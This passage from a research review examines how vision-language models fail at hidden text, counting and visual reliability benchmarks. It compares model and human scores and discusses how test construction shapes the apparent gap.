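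Contrast mattered much less. A filter that raises local contrast but keeps the texture lowered the score by about half a point. A filter that smooths texture while preserving strong edges added 5.8 points, and reducing the picture to three levels of brightness, which also flattens texture, added 10.8. This fits with Li and colleagues' attempts at squinting, which did not blur the picture and failed. *SMSP* (2026) had already proposed that fine background detail draws a model's attention away from the coarse hidden content. Its remedy, giving the model extra views at several scales, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 13.0% to 84.0% on the paper's own set of pictures.

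### Training with a second copy of the picture

Giving Qwen3.5-9B the one-eighth copy alongside the original raised its SquintBench score from 26.50 to 58.96 without training. But the second picture has to accompany every question, including those about ordinary images, and it lowered the model's score on science diagrams from 86.66 to 52.36. Peng and colleagues wanted a model that needed only the original. They started with two identical copies of Qwen3.5-9B and trained one, the student, while keeping the other, the teacher, fixed.

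1. The student receives the original image and an instruction, and writes eight answers.
2. The teacher receives the same image and instruction, plus the one-eighth copy and the correct text.
3. Both models go through each of the student's answers token by token. At every step, each gives a probability for every possible next token.
4. Training adjusts the student so that its probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

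The quantity that training reduces is

difference = ½ KL(T‖M) + ½ KL(S‖M)

Here T and S are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and M is their average. KL(T‖M) is the sum of T × log(T/M) over the possible tokens, so the difference is zero when teacher and student agree. To save computation, the researchers compared the student's 100 most likely tokens and lumped the rest together.

Suppose the student is about to answer that a picture contains no text. The teacher, which has the shrunken copy and the correct text, gives a high probability to starting a transcription instead, and the student shifts in that direction. For a blurred character, the teacher may also give some probability to similar-looking characters. The student could not learn which characters are easy to confuse from a correct transcript alone.

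The training set had 5,905 examples, including 3,489 synthetic images made for hidden-text training. About a third of these images contained no hidden text, so a student model that reported text in every image would have done badly. The remaining 2,416 examples were ordinary text-reading tasks and questions about images. No complete string from the synthetic training text appears in SquintBench.

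| Version of Qwen3.5-9B | SquintBench | Scanned documents (DocVQA) | Science diagrams (AI2D) | Text reading (OCRBench, out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.50 | 95.93 | 86.66 | 879 |
| Original model with extra one-eighth copy | 58.96 | 95.37 | 52.36 | 834 |
| Trained on correct transcripts | 72.47 | 64.73 | 85.52 | 722 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 73.55 | 92.31 | 82.12 | 728 |
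| Trained with the teacher | 88.61 | 92.98 | 85.33 | 833 |

The student scored within ten points of people. It lost about three points on scanned documents and 46 out of 1,000 on general text reading, far less than a model lost when trained on correct transcripts. Shrinking the pictures no longer helped. The student scored 49.64 on one-eighth-size copies, presumably because shrinking destroys strokes that it had learned to find at full size.

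### What the teacher contributed

The researchers repeated the training with different information for the teacher. The student always received only the original.

| Given to the teacher besides the original image | Student's score on SquintBench |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.96 |
| Correct text | 41.79 |
| One-eighth copy | 54.68 |
| Correct text and one-eighth copy | 88.61 |
| Correct text and a shrunken copy of a different image | 78.60 |
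| Wrong text and one-eighth copy | 64.00 |

Surprisingly, the correct text by itself helped little, perhaps because of how the teacher ranked empty answers. The untrained student gave an empty answer, reporting no hidden text, for 123 of 256 images that contained some. A teacher given the correct text but no shrunken copy still ranked the empty answer first in 106 of those 123 cases. When it also had the copy, it did so in only five.

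The table only partly supports Peng and colleagues' conclusion that the copy supplies visual information specific to each image. A shrunken copy of the wrong image raised the score by 37 points over the correct text alone, and using the right image added another ten. Much of the benefit therefore came from something any second picture could provide, perhaps by making the teacher less likely to accept that the image contained no text.

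It also mattered that the student practised on its own answers. When the teacher wrote the answers in advance, the student reached only 77.57.

The method doesn't suit every model. Training with a teacher raised InternVL 3.5-8B from 12.07 to 73.37, above the 60.87 it reached with transcripts, but Ministral 3-3B reached only 12.51 with a teacher, compared with 48.11 with transcripts. Ministral's teacher often failed to repeat the correct text even when it had been given it. Given a person's name, it once wrote a description of a book.

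### Which part of the model had to change

Fu and colleagues found that on most of their matching tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder. For hidden text, training the encoder helped more. Teacher training raised the score from 26.50 to only 29.25 with the encoder frozen, to 71.12 with the language model frozen, and to 88.61 when both could change. Training on transcripts showed a similar pattern, reaching 27.29 with the encoder frozen and 72.47 when both could change. If the encoder's original features had already held the characters in a readable form, training the language model alone should have helped much more.

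After the model was trained, the probes' AUC for telling Chinese characters apart rose from 0.718 to 0.975, while for Latin letters it rose only from 0.612 to 0.779. Yet on SquintBench the trained model scored higher on Latin letters (94.20) than on Chinese characters (84.09). The probes used synthetic pictures, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a probe on averaged features can badly understate what a model can read. The training comparison is therefore better evidence of a weak encoder than the low probe scores are.

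The researchers also checked that the student was using the letters rather than guessing from the scene. In 200 synthetic images, they took the visual tokens on and around the hidden characters, which covered 38% of the picture, and replaced them with an average of the background tokens. Accuracy fell from 90.5% to 71.5%, but it was 91.0% when they replaced the same number of background tokens instead. The student could still read most of the text without the original tokens, probably because attention in the encoder had already spread some of their information to other tokens.

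The student also improved on hidden-text collections from other groups. On HC-Bench, the 2025 collection of words and objects hidden in scenes, it read 44.6% of the words, up from 1.8%. The student's training pictures were made with the same family of hiding tools as HC-Bench, so the benchmark tests it on new words and scenes more than on a new way of hiding text.

### Why shrinking the picture worked so well in 2025

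The HC-Bench retest also conflicted with an earlier result. Li and colleagues had reported that every model they tested read more than 90% of the hidden words when they shrank the pictures, but later groups got far lower scores from unmodified models.

| | Models | Shrunken size | Hidden words read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Eleven | 32 to 128 pixels | 91.1% to 100% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | Five | One-eighth scale | 12.5% to 33.9% |
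| Peng and colleagues, 2026 | Same five | 40 × 40 pixels | 8.9% to 25.0% |
| Chen and Soydaner, 2026 | Qwen2-VL-2B | 64 pixels on the longer side | 5.4% |

Shrinking the images helped Peng and colleagues' five models, which read between 1.8% and 5.4% of the words at full size, but there is disagreement about how much it helped.

None of the retested models was among the original eleven. Chen and Soydaner think their model failed because it was small and because shrinking the images left too little for its encoder to work with. That can't explain the low scores of Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5, which are much newer than the 2025 models.

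The picture sizes were similar. HC-Bench images are 512 to 1,440 pixels on a side, so one-eighth copies measure 64 to 180 pixels, mostly within the original range. But Li and colleagues gave a range, not a single size, so a model may have had more than one attempt at a picture. Lenient marking is also unlikely to be the reason, because they required the exact word and had people check the answers.

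The remaining explanation, which seems the most likely, is that the 2025 scores counted answers to the follow-up question, which named the hidden word. This isn't certain, because Chen and Soydaner write that they followed the published prompts and scoring rules. If those included the follow-up question, their model still failed.

The poor result of the two human readers, who recovered 35.7% of the words, doesn't rule out the original scores either. In *VACoT*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to choose its own image adjustments, such as resizing, filtering and rotating. It answered 74.1% of HC-Bench's text questions correctly, compared with 4.5% for the model it was based on, so the words are evidently more readable than the two people found them.

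Accuracy also depends heavily on how strongly the tool imposes the word on the scene. In *ControlTrace*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) hid four-letter strings at three strengths and gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B copies 40 pixels wide, telling it that there was a hidden word. The model read 9.1% of the strings at strength 1.0, 68.8% at 1.5 and 82.9% at 2.0. HC-Bench used strengths of 1.2 to 1.4, where a score between the first two would be expected. Half of the *ControlTrace* strings were invented words, which probably lowered the scores. In a separate test, replacing real words with anagrams cut accuracy on the shrunken copies by 34.8 points, so some correct answers come from guessing a familiar word from a few letters.

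The scoring rule can also change the result. Chen and Soydaner report that the same small model got 98.2% of HC-Bench right when it answered separately about seven versions of each picture, including blurred and high-contrast ones. But they counted a picture as correct if any of the seven answers was right, and a user who doesn't know what is hidden can't tell which answer that is. Liu and colleagues tried a version of this method on their own hidden words. At least one answer was right for 43.0% of the pictures, but a vote among the seven answers was right for only 23.0%.

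For their own method, Liu and colleagues trained a small separate network to reconstruct the black-and-white shape that the hiding tool had started from. They gave that reconstruction to the vision-language model, so the model didn't have to find the hidden layer itself. Accuracy on outlines of animals and objects averaged 60.2%, compared with 6.3% for the original pictures and 19.4% for shrunken ones, so the model could name many of the shapes once the network had removed the scene. But accuracy on outlines fell to 4.8% with one different hiding tool, so the network had partly learned to undo one particular process.

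### Two texts in the same place

Shrinking works almost perfectly on pictures of text in Decoy Font, a typeface the AI researcher Eric Lu released in 2026. The font draws two letters in the same place, one as a thin, sharp outline and the other as soft shading. According to Dezeen's *Decoy Font by Mixfont* (2026), people can read both by squinting or moving, but they usually see the shaded letters more vividly.

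İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (*Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, 2026) used the font to make 300 pictures, each with two different phrases of the same length. They tested ten people and six models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families. A plain instruction asked for all the text. A detailed one explained that there were two layers and told the model to read the outlines first, then look at the shading as if the picture were blurred.

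| | Outlined text, 512 pixels | Shaded text, 512 pixels | Outlined text, 64 pixels | Shaded text, 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.7% | 96.3% | 0% | 98.7% |
| Models, plain instruction | 80.3% to 98.7% | 0% | 0% | 93.7% to 100% |
| Models, detailed instruction | 94.0% to 99.7% | 0% to 1.0% | 0% | 95.0% to 100% |

At the larger size, the models read the outlines but almost never the shading, even when given a full explanation of where to find it. At 64 pixels the outlines vanish, and the same models read the shading about as well as people. The human score at the larger size may be slightly too high, because participants saw the pictures at both sizes and the small copy reveals the shaded phrase. They also had no time limit.

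The detailed instruction made some models report a second phrase. The two Gemini models gave nearly two phrases per picture on average, but the second was usually unrelated to the shaded text. In some answers, the model got a few letters right and filled in the rest with a plausible guess, so it was detecting a little of the shading.

The difference from HC-Bench probably comes from what remains after shrinking. Once the thin outlines disappear, nothing obscures the dark letters, whereas a shrunken landscape still contains patches of light and dark that aren't part of the word. Half of HC-Bench's hidden words are also in Chinese or other non-Latin scripts, and Li and colleagues note that shrinking can merge the thin strokes of Chinese characters.

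The study tested two variants of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, but not a third, Sol. In *Decoy Font*, a forum thread started by ray__, several people reported that Sol read the shaded phrase in the font's demonstration image after they told it to look for a hidden message. Sol also named the typeface in one answer, so it may have recognised the example or looked it up. These were a few informal trials on one well-known picture. Others in the thread reported that ChatGPT and Gemini gave only the outlined text when nobody mentioned a second message.

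## What the strongest models still get wrong, November 2026

Two tests from November 2026 differ widely on how well the best models answer questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on Google DeepMind's set of 544 short questions. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 2,876 questions collected at ByteDance. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6% of them within three tries, but only 27.5% of those about counting.

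The questions in Humanity's First Exam and HumanSightBench look similar. One in Humanity's First Exam shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. One in HumanSightBench shows three egg trays and asks how many eggs they can hold.

### Why the scores differ

| | Humanity's First Exam | HumanSightBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 544, of which 316 include an image | 2,876, all with an image |
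| Human check | At least three of four people right | All three people right within 60 seconds |
| Model check | At least one older model made an error | Questions that models had mastered removed |
| Score | Share of single answers that are correct | Share of questions solved in at least one of three tries |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.2% | 37.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 65.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | – |

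Different model versions explain little of the gap between scores on HumanSightBench and Humanity's First Exam. GPT-6.2 Astra was not tested on HumanSightBench, but the two OpenAI models tested on both scored 31 and 50 points lower on HumanSightBench. The scoring rules make the gap look smaller than it is, because a model gets credit for a HumanSightBench question if one of its three answers is correct. With four tries at each question, GPT-6 Astra solved 98.0% of Humanity's First Exam.

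The text-only questions in Humanity's First Exam don't explain the gap either. GPT-6 Astra's score on the whole test is equivalent to about 17 wrong answers out of 544. Even if all of them were in the 204-question vision category, the model would have answered more than 91% of that category correctly.

The human checks should have had the opposite effect, since HumanSightBench's rule is stricter. Its questions passed only if all three reviewers independently answered correctly and none flagged the question as ambiguous. For Humanity's First Exam, four people answered one question from each group of four related ones, and three of them had to be right.

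Humanity's First Exam used a panel of models to choose its questions, keeping a question if at least one model made at least one error in four attempts. The panel included Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that later scored only 64.7% on the finished test, so a question could qualify because of a single error by a weak model. Almost all of the models in the main results came out after question collection had ended.

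Su and colleagues instead removed questions that models already answered reliably. Suppose a model can answer 95 of 100 candidate questions, and screening removes 90 of those 95. The model then gets five of the remaining ten right, so its score falls from 95% to 50% although its vision has not changed. Su and colleagues do not name the screening models or state how many questions they removed, and they acknowledge that the effect on the rankings is unknown. The 65.6% they report therefore describes performance on the questions that remained and does not estimate how often GPT-6 Astra fails at ordinary visual tasks.

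### Sixteen correct answers in a row

Kelly and colleagues mainly tested whether a model gets an easy task right every time. They grouped their questions into 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, colours or layout. Every model answered every question six times, without tools.

Their main score estimates the chance that a model would answer all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. If c of the six answers to a question were correct, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

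question reliability = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c, and C(6, 4) is 15. Six correct answers give a reliability of 1, five give 5/15, four give 1/15, and three or fewer give 0. The family's score is the product of its four question reliabilities. For example, a model that answers three questions correctly all six times and makes one error on the fourth scores 1 × 1 × 1 × 5/15, or 33%, although 23 of its 24 answers are correct.

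About 11 of the 544 questions account for nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors, and the model gets most of these questions wrong repeatedly. It got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so very few questions had a mix of right and wrong answers. If its errors were independent, its accuracy of 97.8% per answer would give it 16 right answers in a row about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶), but it scored 92.4%.

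These questions are spread over different families. If the questions averaged 97.5% reliability and failures on the four questions in a family were unrelated, the family score would be 0.975⁴, or 90.4%, only two points below the actual result. Kelly and colleagues found the same pattern in the other leading models, where failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants. This suggests that the models usually have the skill a family tests but fail because of something about one picture or wording. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of 18 models failed the same variant.

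Small differences in ordinary accuracy become large differences in family reliability. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy was 91.2%, 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra's, but its family reliability was 63.0%, 29.4 points below Astra's. Some of that gap comes from refusals and answers that ran out of space, and counting these as correct would raise Claude's family reliability to 67.4%.

The study did not measure human reliability in the same way, so nobody knows how often a person would get all 16 right. On the 136 original questions that remained in the test, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy on the full set.

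### Reliability on images

The vision category has 51 families, covering counting, colours, text in images, charts, and arrows or pointing hands.

| Model | Single answers correct | Family reliability, all | Vision | Mathematics and symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% | 97.5% |
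| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 46.5% |

Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, accuracy on single answers rose by only one point, but reliability on vision rose from 73.9% to 90.2%. That is equivalent to about eight more families out of 51 and accounts for roughly two thirds of the model's overall gain in reliability. The questions were newly written, so practice on the test itself probably doesn't explain the gain, though it could explain the rapid rise in BabyVision scores. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 88.9% on reasoning and language, so vision is no longer a special weakness for it on this test, though it still is for most of the other models.

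Across all 18 models, visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting (23%). In 173 of the 303 cases involving miscounting, the answer was off by one or had one wrong element. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, contributed to 16% of all classified failures.

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, read the answers and assigned these causes. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the exercise and chose the same cause 84% of the time. The 73% figure mainly describes weaker models, because they made most of the errors. The two lowest-ranked models gave about a third of the 5,552 wrong answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73.

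### More reasoning helps vision least

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at lower reasoning settings. On Gemini 4 Carbon, the high setting raised reliability by 42.4 points on mathematics and symbols, a category that also includes sorting lists and editing strings of letters. It added only 3.1 points on vision.

| Model | Vision, low effort | Vision, highest effort | Mathematics, low effort | Mathematics, highest effort |
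|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 83.7% | 90.2% | 57.2% | 98.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 66.8% | 69.9% | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35.9% | 55.7% | 43.9% | 85.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.9% | 51.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 62.1% | 47.9% | 85.5% | 93.3% |

The effect on vision ranged from a gain of nearly 20 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to a loss of 14 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Averaged over the 18 models, the highest setting added 29.7 points on logical deduction and 1.9 on counting objects, the smallest gain of the 20 kinds of question. The small gain on counting fits Budny and colleagues' finding that written reasoning did not significantly help models count overlapping shapes, even though counting may seem like the visual task most suited to working step by step.

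A small amount of reasoning can still change a model's score. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with reasoning switched off, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort, so going beyond low effort brought no further gain. *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) also found an uneven effect on visual tasks at three levels of difficulty. Allowing 4,000 tokens of written reasoning raised accuracy on the middle level from 56.17% to 64.67%, but lowered it on the hardest from 36.42% to 25.40%. Raising the limit to 16,000 tokens recovered only 1.43 points of that loss.

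### What people find hard

People and models had trouble with different kinds of question. Kelly and colleagues ranked 19 kinds by human accuracy and by model accuracy, and the two rankings had a correlation of −0.64, where 1 means the same order and −1 the exact reverse. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and the hardest for models.

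The two rankings come from different sets of questions. Human accuracy covers all 315 original questions, including 64 that the researchers later dropped because fewer than three of the four people solved them. Model accuracy covers only the 136 that remained. Human and model percentages therefore can't be meaningfully compared. Comparing the rankings is also less reliable, because few questions of some kinds remained (only two on logical deduction, for instance).

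The broad pattern is more secure. Five models that the researchers used while writing the test answered all 315 questions and also did best on mathematics and worst on vision, whereas people did best on vision. But every question was included because some model had failed it, and people worked without calculators or other tools. Many of the people's errors were slips in tedious work, such as missing a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence. The pattern therefore applies to questions of this kind, not to mathematics and vision in general.

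Even within vision, the questions that more people solved were not easier for models. Models averaged 81% on the original questions that all four people solved and 88% on those that three of the four solved.

### The profile of HumanSightBench

HumanSightBench has far more image questions, which allows a more detailed breakdown. The scores below count a question as correct if the model answers it correctly at least once in three tries.

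| Category | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling fine details apart | 181 | 83.4% | 61.9% | 46.4% |
| Shapes and charts | 722 | 82.5% | 73.1% | 57.9% |
| Following lines and contours | 118 | 66.9% | 57.6% | 29.7% |
| Recognising objects, actions and colours | 201 | 66.7% | 70.1% | 38.3% |
| Spatial relations and mirror images | 172 | 65.1% | 64.5% | 33.1% |
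| Reading text | 1,318 | 58.0% | 62.7% | 28.8% |
| Grounding (counting and locating abstract concepts) | 164 | 31.7% | 31.1% | 11.6% |
| All | 2,876 | 65.6% | 63.9% | 37.2% |

Nearly half the questions are about reading text, so that category strongly affects the overall score. GPT-6 Astra failed 42% of the text-reading questions, though it did much better on them than on hidden text, where it often replied that it could not read the image. The score for following lines combines several abilities. GPT-6 Astra solved 84.0% of the 25 questions on tracing a line, but only 50.0% of the 32 that involved further visual reasoning.

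Su and colleagues illustrate four types of error with questions that several leading models got wrong in all three tries:

| Type of error | Question | Correct answer | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior substitution | What is the text in the burst-shaped bubble? | cirto | Grito, three times | grito, three times |
| Pseudo-measurement | How many rings match the colour of the marked one? | 106 | 56, 78, 121 | 39, 34, 28 |
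| Gestalt integration failure | What animal is in the image? | Panda | Cat, cat, tiger | Cat, three times |
| Orientation collapse | Where is the fox looking? | Left | Toward the observer, three times | Toward the observer, three times |

All four models in this part of the study answered "Grito" every time. "Grito" is Spanish for "shout", a likely word for a burst-shaped speech bubble. The error resembles that of earlier models, which kept saying that five-legged animals had four legs. The fox's face points forward while its eyes look left, and the models reported the direction of the face.

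The panda is made of zigzag stripes. According to Su and colleagues, the models inferred that it was a cat or tiger from the shape of the ears and the colour of the stripes, without joining the parts into a whole. The models named the wrong animal here, whereas in similar failures on GestaltBench they usually described the surrounding scene.

In the ring puzzle, the models described counting the rings region by region, using coordinates, but their totals ranged from 16 to 171. Su and colleagues call this pseudo-measurement because the written procedure looks precise but the numbers change from one attempt to the next. The puzzle is also an odd example of a task that is easy for people. Reviewers had 60 seconds, so they would have had to count the 106 rings at almost two per second while ignoring the other colours. They were supposed to reject questions that needed extensive manual counting,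 so perhaps the layout allows a shortcut.

The researchers chose these cases from shared failures, so the examples do not show how common each type is. A wrong answer also does not prove that perception was the cause, because a model can misread the question or reason badly. Human reviewers could zoom in and move around the original image, while each model received one copy, which was resized first for some models, including Qwen3.8-Max. A few questions may therefore have been easier for people because they could look closer.

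### How well models count now

GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the eight models on counting in HumanSightBench, with 27.5%, or 36 of 131 questions. Before the researchers added its results, every model in the study had missed the same 61.8% of the counting questions on all three tries. Like the rest of the test, these questions had passed the screening, so other studies give a better idea of where models fail at counting.

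*Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many black dots on a white background nine models could count before their accuracy fell below 80%. The limit was 3 for Grok 4.20, 7 for GPT-5 mini, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimates are rough (Grok's range is 3 to 20), but the best models now count well beyond the five or six objects at which accuracy collapsed in 2024.

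Models find it much harder to count objects in photographs than dots in test pictures. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted the dots correctly in all 50 test pictures, which had up to 60 dots each, but counted the objects correctly in only 52% of photographs containing 8 to 80 objects. That was the best score of the nine models. For photographs with 2 to 10 objects, the best score was 92.2%. Objects in a photograph can overlap and differ in size.

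The researchers then gave the models versions of tools that children use, including a way to place a numbered tag on each object and check the result. The tools rarely improved accuracy, and Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 52% to 45% on the harder photographs. Tags help only if a model can put them in the right places, but they do show how an error arises. In a picture of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, each on a different apple, and answered 24. Missed objects like this one were the main problem in crowded scenes, and they would also produce many of the off-by-one answers in Humanity's First Exam.

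Models can also read a picture correctly and still miscount because they calculate wrongly. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked models to transcribe a grid of points and lines before answering questions such as how many different routes connect two corners. These questions are hard for people too, but the transcript shows whether the model misread the grid. Gemini 3.8 Flash had transcribed the drawing perfectly in 115 of its 144 wrong answers. When it could write a program to do the calculation, misreading became the main source of error on larger grids. It missed 2.8% of horizontal lines and 0.8% of vertical ones. Reading the same picture twice and checking disagreements gave a perfect transcript for 57 of 96 large grids. The number rose to 86 when the second reading used a copy rotated by 90 degrees, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes on an identical picture.

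*PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison with people. It uses 546 photographs of scenes with mirrors and glass. One shows four cats and a reflection of one of them. Separate questions ask how many cats are visible, how many there really are, how many are reflections and how many appear both directly and in a mirror. A model gets credit for the group of questions only if every answer is exactly right. Five people each answered all 4,595 questions and got an average of 95.98% of groups right. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of 40 models, got 13.36% right and GPT-6 Astra got 3.38%, even at the strongest reasoning setting available for each.

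The strict scoring makes these numbers lower than the models' accuracy on individual questions, though the same rule applied to people. Groups have seven questions on average, and a model that had an independent 75% chance of answering each one correctly would get a whole group right about 13% of the time.

Higher-resolution images helped Qwen3.8-27B only slightly. Raising the longer side from 512 to 1,024 pixels increased its share of completed groups from 5.38% to 7.37%, and going up to 4,096 pixels added nothing. Asking all the questions about a scene together helped much more, raising the share to 23.96%. Lu and colleagues suggest that this lets the model see the full set of counts it has to work out. The questions may also clarify each other, since a question about reflections indicates that a visible cat may be a reflection rather than another cat. People may have had an advantage in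 the main test because they could remember the scene from one question to the next, while the models answered each question separately. But even when Qwen had all the questions at once, it completed only a quarter as many groups as people did.

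## What the failures show about how models differ from people

Researchers disagree about what these failures mean. Some conclude that vision-language models hardly see and owe their high scores to language. Others reply that a test's wording, format or viewing conditions may prevent a model from using an ability it has. The failures may also look more extensive than they are, because test makers collect questions that models get wrong. Each explanation fits part of the evidence, and which one applies affects when it makes sense to trust a model to interpret an image.

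### How far language can go without a picture

In *Seeing Is Believing?*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well GPT-4 Turbo could answer the questions in their test, VIA-Bench, without the pictures. The test has 1,004 multiple-choice questions about illusions and odd pictures, such as a hand with six fingers.

| Kind of picture | Random choice | GPT-4 Turbo, no picture | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
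|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual anomalies | 28.45% | 2.85% | 44.49% | 87.45% |
| Colour illusions | 28.36% | 25.87% | 56.82% | 85.57% |
| Motion illusions | 32.69% | 87.95% | 99.36% | 100% |
| Gestalt illusions | 23.08% | 35.04% | 83.76% | 96.58% |
| Geometric and spatial illusions | 29.63% | 61.11% | 89.88% | 98.75% |
| Other illusions | 32.56% | 24.81% | 67.91% | 91.47% |

Averaged over the six kinds, GPT-4 Turbo scored 39.61% without pictures. Six of the 23 model versions that did get the pictures scored lower. The motion illusions are still pictures that seem to move, so anyone who knows that a still picture doesn't move can answer without looking. On the anomalies, the same kind of knowledge is a handicap, because the usual number of fingers is the wrong answer. (GPT-4 Turbo may also have lost points by choosing "Not sure", an option that was never correct.)

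Gemini 3 Pro did far better on anomalies and Gestalt illusions than the model given no pictures, so language can't account for its whole score. Its official average of 69.23%, against 93.30% for people, slightly understates its performance. Hou and colleagues averaged two ways of marking, one of which required an exact answer format and cut Gemini's motion score to 69.87%. The table uses only the other method, which gives Gemini an average of about 74%.

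Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 55.01% to 54.86% with one prompt and 54.32% with another. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained about a point with one prompt and lost about a point with the other. Its only large gain was on motion illusions, where the researchers found it was reasoning from the fact that images are static.

### Performance and competence

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, warned against reading too much into a machine's failures. The title refers to the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. In a puppet show, they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests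 they expected it to fall.

Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer, each based on experiments with image classifiers:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers made the classifiers view pictures through a model of the human retina, fooling them took larger changes, and people who saw the altered cat briefly also took it for a dog.
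- Give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle". A classifier has to pick a label from its list, and people who had to choose from the same labels agreed with it more often than chance.
- Adapt the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small crop until one more cut makes it unrecognisable, whereas networks seemed to get worse gradually. But the crops came from experiments on people. With crops chosen by testing networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

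Some failures of vision-language models seem to occur because incidental demands of a task hide what the models can do. GPT-6 Astra's refusals on SquintBench are weak evidence about what it could have made out, and Claude Fable 5 did far better on BabyVision when it could write programs. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points to similar findings about language models.

A fair test can also confirm a difference. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language so that his vocal tract wouldn't limit him, but he still didn't learn its grammar. Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. Nine convolutional networks performed at or near chance on such problems. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million.

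Even that example has become less clear. The experimenters thought it exposed a basic limit of networks that process an image in a single forward pass, but *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) argued that feedback might not be necessary for visual reasoning tasks.

The distinction between performance and competence is harder to apply when training is involved. Firestone attributes the texture bias of early classifiers to performance, because networks trained on repainted photographs did learn to use shape. But those networks had to be trained to do so, whereas the puppet show reveals knowledge a baby already has. This difference matters to someone choosing a model, who needs to know what it can already do.

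Hidden text is a borderline case. Qwen3.5-9B read far more of it in shrunken pictures, so much of its failure came from the viewing conditions. But the model needed someone else to shrink the picture, while a person can squint without help. If choosing how to look is part of seeing, the model lacked part of the ability. Training later supplied that part, but only when the vision encoder could change, so a better question or answer format would not have been enough.

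### How the choice of questions affects the gap

Suppose a person and a model each answer 90% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The person will get about 90 questions right that the model gets wrong. On a test made of only those questions, the person would score 100% and the model would score zero. A test made of the questions that only the model gets right would give the opposite result.

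Real test makers do something milder, as in the screening for Humanity's First Exam and HumanSightBench. Hou and colleagues also based VIA-Bench's categories partly on where leading models fail. A low score on such a test is partly a result of how its makers built it.

Researchers scrutinize human performance less than model performance when they compare the two. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls one form of this problem "anthropofabulation", the habit of scoring other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. Several tests have this weakness, including *SemVink* and BlindTest, whose makers assumed people would do well but didn't measure how they did.

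Still, researchers could not have collected those 90 questions if people and models always failed the same ones. The gap also remains when researchers make pictures by a fixed rule. In IllusionBench, which was made this way, people named nearly all the hidden objects and GPT-4o named only about a third.

A fixed rule doesn't remove all selection, because researchers still choose which task to study. BlindTest has no eye charts, partly because GPT-4o read them well in early trials. So IllusionBench is good evidence that models from 2024 were bad at finding shapes made of scenery, but it can't show that their vision was generally worse than people's.

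### What would count as human-like vision

A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model sees as people do. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) made this argument about the claim that deep networks are the best available models of human vision. Much of the support for that claim came from benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour. These benchmarks average over many kinds of picture, so they don't show which features of a picture produce a good prediction.

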